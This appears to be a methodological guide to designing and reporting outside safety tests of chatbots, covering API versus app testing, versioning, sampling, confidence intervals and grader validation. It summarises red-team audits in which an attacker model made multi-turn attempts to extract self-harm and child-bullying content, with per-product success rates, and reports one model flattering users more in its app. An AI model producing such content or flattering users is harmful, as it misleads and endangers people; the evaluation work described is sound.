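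While Steel and colleagues were testing, Google replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with Gemini 3.5 Flash, so they ran the whole API test again, with 60 attacks on each model. The overall success rate changed little, from 58% to 62%. But successes fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12 for attacks seeking self-harm content, and rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6 for attacks seeking messages to bully a child. These changes are large, although they come from small groups of attacks. A reader who saw only the overall rates would conclude that the new model behaved like the old one.

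Some model versions are available for only a few days. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. A tester could have found a real problem in that snapshot that nobody could reproduce after it was withdrawn.

For these reasons, a report needs the dates of the first and last samples as well as a version. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations through "chat-latest" between 20 and 30 June 2026, 60 before the update of 24 June and 40 after it. If 6 of the first 60 fail and 16 of the last 40 do, the failure rate is 10% before the update and 40% after it, and the combined rate of 22% is wrong for both systems. A reader who has both dates can find the update in the developer's log and ask for the results to be split. A reader who has only "June 2026" can't tell whether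 the tests ran before or after the update, and the publication date doesn't show when they ran. Saving a time for every conversation is even better, and most software does this automatically.

### An audit that compared apps with APIs

Steel, Owen and Bridgman of McGill University examined whether chatbots protect people from the harms listed in Bill C-34, an online safety bill that the Canadian government introduced in June 2026. Their audit tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the API and the web app. It tested Meta AI only through the web app because Meta AI had no public API at the time.

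The team wrote ten harmful goals covering six of the bill's seven categories, and left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. An open-source language model played a determined user who had up to 20 turns to obtain the harmful content. A second open-source model graded each reply. The team ran each goal three times each in English and French on each of the seven systems, which gave 420 valid runs. The chatbots fully complied in 145 of these runs (35%).

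| Product | Successful attacks through the API | Successful attacks in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

ChatGPT's app looked much safer than its API in the audit, but the audit cannot show that the safeguards OpenAI adds to the app are the reason. The team tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, whereas the app mostly used GPT-5.3-mini. As Steel and colleagues acknowledge, the 24-point gap could come from the app's safeguards, the difference between the models, or both. They chose GPT-5.3-chat because its abilities fall between those of the two models in the app. That was sensible for comparing ability, but ability is a poor guide to how readily a model refuses. Testing GPT-5.3-mini through the API, if OpenAI offered it there, would have helped to separate the explanations.

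The team sent its requests through OpenRouter, a broker for many companies' models, which may pass a request to the developer or to another company that hosts the model. The results are relevant to the many third-party apps that use the same route, but they may not match results from the developer's own API.

ChatGPT's safety advantage in the app also varied by request. It helped find tools for making fake intimate images in all six runs in the app and all six through the API. It complied with requests for messages to bully a child in four of six runs in the app and all six through the API.

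Meta AI's low figure has a different weakness, because the app blocked 87% of its runs outright, often at the harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. The audit counted only harmful answers, so a product that refused everything would have had a perfect score. Results also varied between repeated runs in 27% of the 140 combinations of system, goal and language, with the chatbot complying in at least one run and not in another.

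The team argues for the bill in the same document, and a federal department partly funds the observatory's work, so readers have reason to check the interpretation of the results. However, the audit is unusually open about which systems it tested. It names the models behind each app and explains how they weaken its most eye-catching comparison. It is less helpful about dates, giving the test period only as May and June. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, so if the app's GPT-5.5 conversations used that model, readers cannot tell which ones came before the update.

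### Which claims each access surface supports

An API test supports claims about a named model under stated settings. It also gives some idea of how another company's product built on that model would behave without added safeguards. It does not show how the model behaves in the developer's own app. The suicide audit of 17 models includes the model that serves free ChatGPT users, but the researchers reached it through OpenRouter without a system prompt, so their results are only indirect evidence about free ChatGPT.

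The strongest evidence for this limit comes from *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, a Stanford study of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers sent identical questions through the API and the chat app within seconds of each other, and repeated each question five times. Across nine benchmarks, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The largest gap was on a test of whether a model sides with whoever tells the story in a personal dispute. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse in the app, meaning that it flattered users more. In some cases the app version scored higher, and one ranking reversed on a test of social bias, where GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but lost to it in the app.

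The researchers then tried to reproduce the app's behaviour through the API. In the five systems where they could test this, adding system prompts that people had published as the apps' own reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the team could not confirm that the app and the API used the same model snapshot. Outside testers have the same problem, so they cannot rely on copying a few settings to make API results match the app's.

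An app test supports a claim about what a particular kind of account received in a particular place and period. The public often wants to know this, but it is only weak evidence about the model itself. App tests are also harder to scale up. The Stanford team limited itself to 150 queries every three hours and noted that terms of service may forbid automated use of the apps.

Some testers build a copy of another company's chatbot by connecting to the same underlying model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that testing a copy is faster and probably cheaper, but the results may not match the real product's. Testers who use a copy should say so in the headline claim and list the parts they had to guess.

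### How the harness changes results

For tests in which a model carries out a long task, the harness matters as much as the access surface. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better in its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking skills, when the harness used compaction. These tasks take many steps, and the record of commands and results grows too long for the model to use well. Compaction shortens that record while keeping the information the task needs. A tester whose harness lacked compaction could conclude that the model was unable to complete an attack, when a better-equipped user could get it to succeed.

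The right harness depends on the claim. OpenAI recommends the strongest realistic harness for claims about what a model can do, and a shared harness or fixed set of harnesses for comparisons between models. For claims about safeguards, the harness should match what the relevant attacker could build. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. That makes sense if customers use Codex, but it means the developer supplies part of the test setup.

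A developer can change its harness as well as its models. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed how its Agents API, a service that runs long tasks for customers, performs compaction by default. A report on a long task should therefore name the harness and its version, and list the tools, the number of retries, any time or token limits, and whether compaction was on. For a chat test, one line can be enough, such as "typed by hand into the app, one question per chat".

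### Levels of evaluator access

A tester can also report how much the developer revealed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) proposes three levels for this. The levels combine access to the model with information about it, and are meant for evaluators who work with a developer.

At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators can query the model and receive basic information, including the system prompt and the model's tools and permissions. AL2 adds limited access to the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and more detail on its settings and safeguards. AL3 provides full access to the internal workings and comprehensive information about the model's training data, testing and safety measures. The researchers believe the levels correspond to three standards in the EU's code of practice,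 from "best practice" at AL1 to "more innovative" methods at AL3.

Most outside tests of commercial products fall below AL1, and the researchers warn that usage limits can then keep the number of samples too low. Including the line "Public access only, below AL1" in a report is useful because it tells readers that nobody confirmed the hidden layers. The report still needs to state the access surface, because an app test and an API test would both get the same label.

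### A model entry

The entries below describe two invented tests of an invented chatbot called Orin. The first is the reporter's test of medical advice, and the second is a university's test of the same developer's model. Each entry lists the unknowns so the developer can fill them in or dispute them.

| Item | Reporter's app test | University's API test |
|---|---|---|
| Access surface | Free phone app, version 5.2 | Developer's own API, no broker |
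| Model and version | Menu label "Orin 3 Fast"; snapshot unknown | "orin-3-fast-2026-01-15", a fixed snapshot according to the developer |
| First and last samples | 3 March 2026, 14:10 and 16:45 GMT | 9 and 13 March 2026; time saved for every sample |
| Reasoning setting | None visible | "Medium" |
| System prompt | Developer's default, text unseen | None sent; unknown whether the developer adds one |
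| Tools and memory | Web search on, could not be disabled; memory off; new chat for each question | None |
| Harness | None; questions typed by hand | Script sending one question per conversation, no retries |
| Safety filters | Default; two block notices seen; silent filtering unknown | Default; three refusals marked by the API; silent filtering unknown |
| Account and stated age | New free account; stated age 37; no teen notice; age classification unknown | University's paid account; no user age sent |
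| Country and language | Ireland, no VPN; English | Ireland; English |
| Help from the developer | None; public access only, below AL1 | None; public access only, below AL1 |
| What the result describes | Answers that this free account received on 3 March | Answers from this snapshot under these settings, not from the Orin app |

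## Sampling settings, number of samples and uncertainty

The same model snapshot can give different answers to the same question. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this changes a safety result. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small models with published weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, at different temperatures and with different seeds (the numbers that start the software's random choices). An automatic grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

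A tester who sent each request only once would have seen none of this variation. A report therefore needs to include the settings that control randomness, the number of answers used to calculate each figure, and the range of failure rates consistent with the result.

### Settings that control randomness

When Larsen changed only the seed, the label changed for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

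At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely next piece of text, so in theory the answer should never vary. But Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. Larsen thinks tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips are the likely cause. Some of the label changes at temperature 0 came from the grader rather than the model. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 therefore still needs to repeat some prompts. The results may also differ from what customers see, because most products probably don't run at temperature 0.

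An API tester should report the temperature, the seed if there is one, and the limit on answer length, since a short limit can cut off an answer before the harmful part. The tester should also report top-p and top-k, which restrict the random choice to the most likely pieces of text. For any setting the tester didn't change, the tester should write "API default" and the date. App testers usually can't see any of these settings, so it is enough for them to write "sampling settings hidden by the app".

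### What to count

A report needs to list the number of distinct prompts separately from the number of samples per prompt. "500 samples" could mean 500 prompts sent once each or five prompts sent 100 times each, and the second test provides very little evidence about how the model responds to other prompts.

Suppose a tester holds 10 conversations, each with 20 turns, and three of them contain one unsafe reply each. The failure rate is 30% per conversation but 1.5% per reply. Both figures are correct, and a reader needs the number of turns to convert one to the other.

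Retries can change the measured failure rate without anyone noticing. If a script resends a prompt after each refusal, for up to three tries in total, a 10% failure rate per try becomes about 27% per prompt.

Testers also have to decide what to do with runs that break down. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) stopped any query that ran longer than 120 seconds and counted it as a wrong answer, because a customer would also have received nothing useful. That rule makes sense for a test of ability, but in a safety test a missing answer is neither safe nor unsafe. Suppose that 100 conversations produce 10 unsafe answers, 70 safe ones and 20 timeouts. The failure rate is 10% if timeouts count as safe, 12.5% if the tester drops them and 30% if they count as unsafe. The report should give the number of discarded runs and the reason for discarding them.

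The last entry is the rule for stopping. A tester who continues until the first failure, then divides one by the number of tries, will usually overestimate the failure rate. If the true rate is 2%, estimates calculated this way average about 8%, because a chance early failure produces a high estimate (33% for a failure on the third try). Fixing the number of samples beforehand avoids the problem. A tester who did stop at the first failure can report "first unsafe answer on the 31st try" and leave out the percentage.

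### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Let p be the chance that one sample is unsafe. If k samples are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| True failure rate | 10 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

If a model fails in 2% of its responses, a tester who takes 10 samples will miss the failure more than four times out of five. The tester would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

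The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. It is the highest failure rate p at which n samples would still produce no failures 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is about 14% for 20 samples and 3% for 100, and a tester needs 299 samples without a failure to get it below 1%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, because the tester is asking only how high the rate could be.

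Carter and Woolson warn doctors against concluding from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness also matters in chatbot tests, because if a grader overlooks half of the unsafe answers, the 14% bound becomes 28%.

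Larsen recommends far fewer samples than this: one per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. But Larsen checked how often a small number of samples gave the same label as the majority of a larger set. At temperature 1, one sample matched the majority of five 90.3% of the time, and three matched it 94.8%. Under this rule, a model that refuses 16 times and helps four times counts as refusing. Three samples may be enough to learn what a model usually does, but they have only a 6% chance of revealing a failure that happens 2% of the time.

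The study also doesn't show how larger models behave, since all four it tested had between 7 and 12 billion weights. Stability varied widely by topic too. Larsen classed 89% of the copyright requests as unstable but none of the 15 self-harm requests, so a tester can't assume that one number of samples suits every topic.

### The worst of many tries

Evaluators can legitimately report a model's worst answer, but they need to state how many tries it took to get it. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton researchers recommend reporting worst-case outcomes alongside the average, because a rare catastrophic failure may matter more than frequent harmless ones.

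Suppose chatbot A gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time and chatbot B does so 5% of the time, but a tester tries each prompt 100 times on A and only 10 times on B. If the tester counts a prompt as failed when any try was unsafe, A fails on about 63% of prompts and B on about 40%, which makes the safer chatbot look more dangerous.

A tester can create the same problem by repeating a whole test and publishing only the worst run. A chatbot that fails 20% of the time has about a 20% chance of failing six or more questions in a set of 20. If the tester runs the set five times, there is about a 66% chance that the worst run has at least six failures. The reporter's headline of 30% could easily come from such a chatbot, even if every number in the story were accurate.

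Readers who know the number of tries can estimate the failure rate per try from the share of prompts that failed at least once, but only if the prompts are about equally risky. In Larsen's results, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied in 5.9% of its answers. If every prompt had carried the same risk, the model would have complied at least once in 20 tries on 70% of prompts. However, the label never changed on 68% of prompts, so the true share was at most about 38%. The failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. It is therefore better for testers to publish the number of failures for each prompt than to leave readers to estimate the rate.

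The number of attempts should include those the tester abandoned. For a chain of reworded questions, which Kaur treats as a single trial, the report can give its length and the number of other chains that failed.

### A range for the failure rate

A percentage from a small test can differ noticeably from the true rate by chance alone. ISED proposes that almost all evaluations include a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate. If testers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. In ISED's example, a model succeeds on 83 of 100 questions and the interval is 74% to 89%.

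ISED doesn't name its formula, but the Wilson interval reproduces these numbers. NIST's statistics handbook page *Confidence intervals* explains that the method tests every possible true rate and keeps those consistent with the result.

Let s be the observed share and n the number of independent samples. If the true rate is p, the observed share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time it lands within z = 1.96 standard deviations of p. The interval therefore contains every p for which

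(s − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n.

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms in p gives a quadratic:

(1 + z²/n) p² − (2s + z²/n) p + s² ≤ 0.

The two solutions are the ends of the interval:

p = [s + z²/(2n) ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For ISED's example, s is 0.83, n is 100 and z² is 3.84. The middle of the interval is (0.83 + 0.0192)/1.0384, or 0.818. The distance to each end is 1.96 × √(0.001411 + 0.000096)/1.0384, or 0.073. The interval therefore runs from 74% to 89%, as ISED reports.

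The method in many introductory textbooks, s ± z√(s(1 − s)/n), gives 76% to 90% here, which is close enough, but it is unreliable when failures are rare. After 20 samples with no failures, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the chatbot never fails. With one failure in 20, the lower end of the range is negative. NIST recommends an exact calculation from the binomial distribution when the number of samples or failures is very small, and most statistics software can do this.

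For the reporter's 6 unsafe answers out of 20, the Wilson interval is 15% to 52%, so a headline of "about a seventh" or "about half" would have been equally consistent with the evidence. The interval accounts only for chance, not for a grader's mistakes or for questions that don't resemble what real users ask.

Intervals also help with rankings. ISED points out that a score of 87 may not be better than a score of 83, because their intervals overlap. But overlap is only a rough guide, and comparing the two models question by question is more sensitive. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which exactly one model succeeded. If a is the number that only the first model got right and b the number that only the second did, the test statistic is (|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b). It must reach 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the models score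 83 and 87 on one run of 100 questions, a and b differ by four, so the statistic can't exceed 9/4, or 2.25, and the test can't find a significant difference.

### Repeated samples of one prompt

All these formulas assume independent samples, but repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent. A chatbot that gives an unsafe answer to a question about sleeping pills is more likely than average to give another when asked the same question again. The tester also learns almost nothing about how the chatbot answers questions about insulin from a hundredth answer about sleeping pills.

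Medical and education researchers have long dealt with this problem, because patients of one doctor or students in one class tend to resemble each other. Let m be the number of samples per prompt and r the correlation between two samples of the same prompt. The variance of the sum of those m samples has m terms for the samples themselves and m(m − 1) terms for the ways they move together, each r times as large. Adding these up and dividing by m, the variance for independent samples, gives the factor by which repetition inflates the uncertainty:

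design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the design effect to work out how many extra students a study needs. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 50 prompts with 10 samples each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 500 samples contain about as much information as 91 independent ones. Taking more samples per prompt could not raise the effective sample size above 100 (50 divided by 0.5).

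A correlation of 0.5 would be unusually high in medicine but is unremarkable for AI models. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated 112 correlations among patients of the same practice and found a median of 0.0185. Mustahsan and colleagues ran several models with search tools on difficult research questions, up to 64 times per question, and found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774. At those values, 500 samples, 10 for each of 50 prompts, are equivalent to between 63 and 134 independent samples. These correlations are for right and wrong answers, so the correlation for unsafe answers may be quite different.

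Researchers who ignore this clustering get intervals that are too narrow, as Littenberg and MacLean explain. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* corrects the Wilson interval by replacing n with the effective sample size. If 50 of the 500 samples are unsafe, the ordinary Wilson interval is 8% to 13%, but with an effective sample size of 91 it is 5% to 18%.

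Testers should use more prompts where possible, rather than more samples per prompt. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of an average score into σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NT), where N is the number of prompts, T is the number of samples per prompt, σ_b² is the variance between prompts and σ_w² is the variance between repeats of one prompt. For a fixed total of NT samples, only the first term depends on how the tester divides them, and it shrinks as N grows. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², 100 prompts with four samples each give a standard error 68% smaller than 10 prompts with 40 each. The paper also gives a simpler standard error formula that treats all NT samples as independent. Testers who repeat their prompts should avoid that formula if they want to generalise beyond those prompts.

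Estimating r takes many repeats, which small testers rarely have. They can instead calculate the share of unsafe answers for each prompt and use those shares as their data. For a rough, cautious figure, they can also set r to 1, which makes the effective sample size equal to the number of prompts. Twenty prompts with five answers each, all safe, would then give an upper bound of 14%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent samples would give.

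### The tested questions and similar ones

Whether clustering matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that could have been in the test.

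In the example with 50 unsafe samples out of 500, the interval for the unsafe rate on the 50 prompts tested is about 8% to 12%. Repeating the prompts more times would narrow this interval, since the only uncertainty is how the chatbot answers those prompts. The interval for similar prompts is wider, at 5% to 18%, because a different 50 prompts might have been easier or harder. The ordinary Wilson interval of 8% to 13% is not appropriate for either purpose.

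NIST's *New Report* summarises a study in which Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three well-known benchmarks and compared ways of calculating uncertainty intervals. For benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions, an interval based on a simple average across questions was much too wide. The same method was valid for generalised accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions, and running each question several times made it more precise. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a ranking that is correct for the benchmark may still be unproven for similar questions.

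The narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy came from generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that is common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

where p is the chance that an AI model answers a given question correctly. Each AI model has its own ability, and the difficulties of the questions follow a bell curve. The software estimates both from the results. For a safety test, a tester could replace "correct" with "unsafe" and estimate which prompts are most likely to cause a failure.

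The method relies on more assumptions than simpler methods do, such as the bell curve, but it also provides some ways to check them. NIST says the estimates were similar to those from simpler methods if the model was well specified. A journalist with 20 questions gains little from the method. It makes more sense for a large study with repeated runs, such as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which included a separate term for each prompt when it analysed results from safety and other benchmarks. That study also adjusted its main tests for the number of comparisons and labelled the rest exploratory. The adjustment matters because, at the 5% level, an average of one in every 20 comparisons will look significant even if no real differences exist.

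Generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the test, so a reporter who chose 20 alarming questions can generalise only to similar questions.

### Consistency across runs

Two systems can have the same average score and behave very differently. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models scored about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models tended to get the same result on repeated tries at the same question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, the results varied more from one try to the next.

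The difference matters for safety. Suppose two chatbots each have a 30% failure rate on a set of ten prompts. Chatbot A always fails on three of the prompts and never on the other seven, while chatbot B fails 30% of the time on every prompt. After five tries per prompt, A has still failed on only three prompts, but B will have failed at least once on about eight. A's developer can look for what those three prompts have in common, but B's developer has no such clue, and B's users can't protect themselves by avoiding certain topics.

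In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, Princeton researchers asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to recommend that reports include the variance across runs for each task. They also argued that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable ability. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. The same AI agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers' combined measure of reliability improved only slightly.

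The paper calls its findings preliminary, and the models it tested are at least a year old. Five runs are too few to find rare failures reliably, since a failure that occurs in 2% of runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in five. But the distinction between steady and erratic failures is useful for any outside test, and reporting it takes one extra column in a spreadsheet.

The number of runs needed to compare configurations also depends on how much results vary from run to run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates how many runs of each configuration would give its average score a reliability of 0.8, where 1 would mean the average was free of run-to-run noise. The standard formula gives four runs if differences between configurations account for half of the variance in single-run scores, and about ten if they account for only 30%.

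### Effort and token budgets

The effort behind each try matters as well as the number of tries. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a tenfold larger token budget raised performance by up to 59%. The test covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The gains required no special skill from the person running it, so anyone with enough money could have achieved them.

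AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended this work to other subjects. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model could complete with an 80% chance of success. For one recent model on hacking tasks, this length rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. AISI recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score.

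More computing didn't help on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, where every model reached its highest score within the usual budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The reporter's test of advice about medicines would therefore probably gain little from a larger token budget, but a test of whether a model can break into a network could be misleading without one.

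OpenAI recommends that reports state the number of turns, tokens, attempts and retries, along with the time and cost. It also suggests giving the expected cost per success when testers have repeated the task. If one attempt costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, the expected cost per success is $40. A 5% success rate may not deter a serious attacker, but an ordinary user would probably give up after two or three tries. For manual tests, the equivalent is the number of testers, the hours they spent and their relevant experience.

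### What a few manual conversations can support

Many outside testers can run only a few conversations, typed by hand into an app. One documented unsafe answer still shows that the failure can happen, but the number of conversations limits what else the tester can conclude.

If one of five conversations produces an unsafe answer, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 4% to 62%. The tester can honestly report this as "one of our five conversations", but "20% of the time" suggests a precision that five conversations can't provide. Five independent conversations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, so the tester can say that no problem appeared but not that the chatbot is safe.

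Five conversations per chatbot are too few to rank chatbots by risk. If two equally risky chatbots get five conversations each and two of the ten go wrong, both failures will fall on the same chatbot 44% of the time. The published comparison will then show two failures for one chatbot and none for the other.

With another hour, the tester can repeat the failed prompt in ten new chats, with memory switched off if the app allows it. The new count should exclude the original failure, because the tester chose the prompt for having failed. If three of the ten repeats fail, the problem is clearly more than a one-off, although the interval for that prompt's failure rate is still 11% to 60%. The tester could then publish: "One of our five conversations with the free app on 3 March produced an unsafe dose. We asked that question ten more times in new chats, and three of the answers were unsafe. We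 don't know how often other questions would produce such answers."

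## Checking the grader against human judgment

A failure rate includes the grader's mistakes, and collecting more answers doesn't remove them. If a grader wrongly flags 15% of safe answers, a chatbot that never gives an unsafe answer will appear to fail 15% of the time. To find out how often a grader is wrong, the tester has to compare its verdicts with careful human judgments of the same answers.

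### Keyword rules, language models and people

The simplest grader is a program that searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". It counts any answer containing one as a refusal and all other answers as unsafe. This costs almost nothing, and anyone who has the list of phrases can repeat the grading exactly. But an answer that begins "I'm sorry you're in pain" and then recommends a dangerous dose counts as a refusal. A refusal in unusual words counts as unsafe, and so does an answer that has no stock phrase but avoids the dangerous part of a request and addresses only the harmless part.

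A language model can grade answers if the tester gives it the prompt, the answer and marking instructions. It handles unusual wording much better, but tone can mislead it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of such graders, cites earlier work in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. It also cites evidence that graders respond more to malicious-sounding language than to usable harmful knowledge, so a vague answer that sounds sinister may count as dangerous. In 2024, Souly and colleagues released StrongREJECT, a grader that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, partly because earlier tests had counted empty answers as successful attacks.

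Human graders understand context, but they get tired, apply different standards and may know which result would make the better story. They may also lack the knowledge to spot an unsafe answer. A pharmacist would probably notice that a dose is too high for a child of a given weight, but a reporter might not. A written rubric that defines what counts as unsafe reduces differences between graders but can't supply missing expertise.

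### Validating a grader step by step

The tester should write the rubric first and use it to settle borderline cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-point scale: refusal, indirect refusal, partial help with caveats, help with reservations, and full help. The last three counted as harmful. Human graders judged whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run.

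That rule would be useless for the reporter's test of medical advice, where accuracy matters most. The reporter's rubric could define an answer as unsafe if it recommends more than the maximum dose on the packet or leaves out a dangerous interaction that the leaflet lists. A vague answer that sends the parent to a pharmacist would count as safe, even if unhelpful.

Next, the tester draws a set of answers for people to check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The easiest way to get one is to pick answers at random from the test, so that each chatbot, topic and language appears about as often as in the full results. Choosing only clear cases would overstate the grader's accuracy.

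At least two people then grade every answer separately, without seeing the machine's grade, which could influence theirs. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI acting as a counsellor, followed this procedure with two experts and 100 dialogues.

A single human grader is not enough, because the machine grader's apparent accuracy depends on whose judgment the tester uses. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three language models to grade whether claims in AI search results had support. The models' grades matched one person's on 80% to 90% of claims and another's on 90% to 95%. The two people had graded different samples, which may explain part of the gap. But one model flagged 12 claims that the first person had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

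The tester should measure how often the two people agree before they discuss their differences. Low agreement often means the rubric is unclear, in which case the tester should rewrite it and start again. Otherwise, the two people can settle their disagreements by discussion or ask a third person to decide. The tester can then compare the machine's labels with the settled ones.

If the automated grader does badly, the tester may want to improve its instructions. The final accuracy figures should then come from a fresh set of answers, since instructions adjusted to fit one set usually work better on that set than on others. The International Network also asks evaluators to document each revision and its effect on the results.

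### Sensitivity, specificity and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a university collects 1,000 answers from a chatbot, and a language model flags 300 of them as unsafe. Two pharmacists grade a random 200 of the 1,000 and settle their disagreements. Their labels compare with the language model's as follows.

| | Pharmacists: unsafe | Pharmacists: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: unsafe | 36 | 24 | 60 |
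| Machine: safe | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the grader flags, here 36 of 40 (90%). Specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes, here 136 of 160 (85%). Some papers use "correct" or "safe" as the positive label, which swaps the two definitions, so a report should define both terms.

The machine and the pharmacists agree on 172 of the 200 answers, or 86%. That sounds good, but a grader that labelled every answer safe would agree with the pharmacists 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

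κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The machine labels 30% of answers unsafe and the pharmacists 20%. If their labels were unrelated, both would label 6% of answers unsafe (0.30 × 0.20) and 56% safe (0.70 × 0.80), for a chance agreement of 62%. The observed agreement is 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common convention describes 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", but these descriptions are arbitrary.

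Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. In *MHSafeEval*, the grader agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of dialogues and caught at least 91% of the harmful ones, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that the grader also flagged about half or more of the dialogues that the experts considered harmless. Most of the dialogues were harmful, so those errors hardly affected the overall agreement.

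Percentages can also mislead if readers don't know what they are percentages of. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, had two experts check 270 automatically graded responses. It reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which is 26 missed responses out of all 270. The usual definition divides by the number of unsafe responses. The paper's other figures imply about 194 unsafe responses, so the grader missed about 13% of them. It also wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe responses, although the paper gives 3.7%, again out of all 270, and describes the grader as rarely too strict. Publishing the numbers of unsafe responses caught and missed, and of safe responses passed and wrongly flagged, prevents this confusion because readers can calculate any of these rates themselves.

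When failures are rare, a random sample may contain too few unsafe answers to measure sensitivity. At a failure rate of 2%, 200 random answers would include about four. The tester can instead check extra flagged answers, but then has to weight the results. Suppose the pharmacists in the university's test check 100 of the 300 flagged answers and find 60 unsafe, and check 100 of the 700 unflagged answers and find 3 unsafe. The raw counts give a specificity of 71% (97 out of 137). Scaled up to all 1,000 answers, they imply about 679 safe answers that passed and 120 that the machine wrongly flagged, which gives the correct specificity of 85%.

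### Correcting the failure rate

A tester who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct the headline figure. Flagged answers include unsafe answers that the grader caught and safe ones that it flagged by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

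With an observed rate of 30%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the true rate is 0.15/0.75, or 20%. The grader's errors account for one-third of the observed rate.

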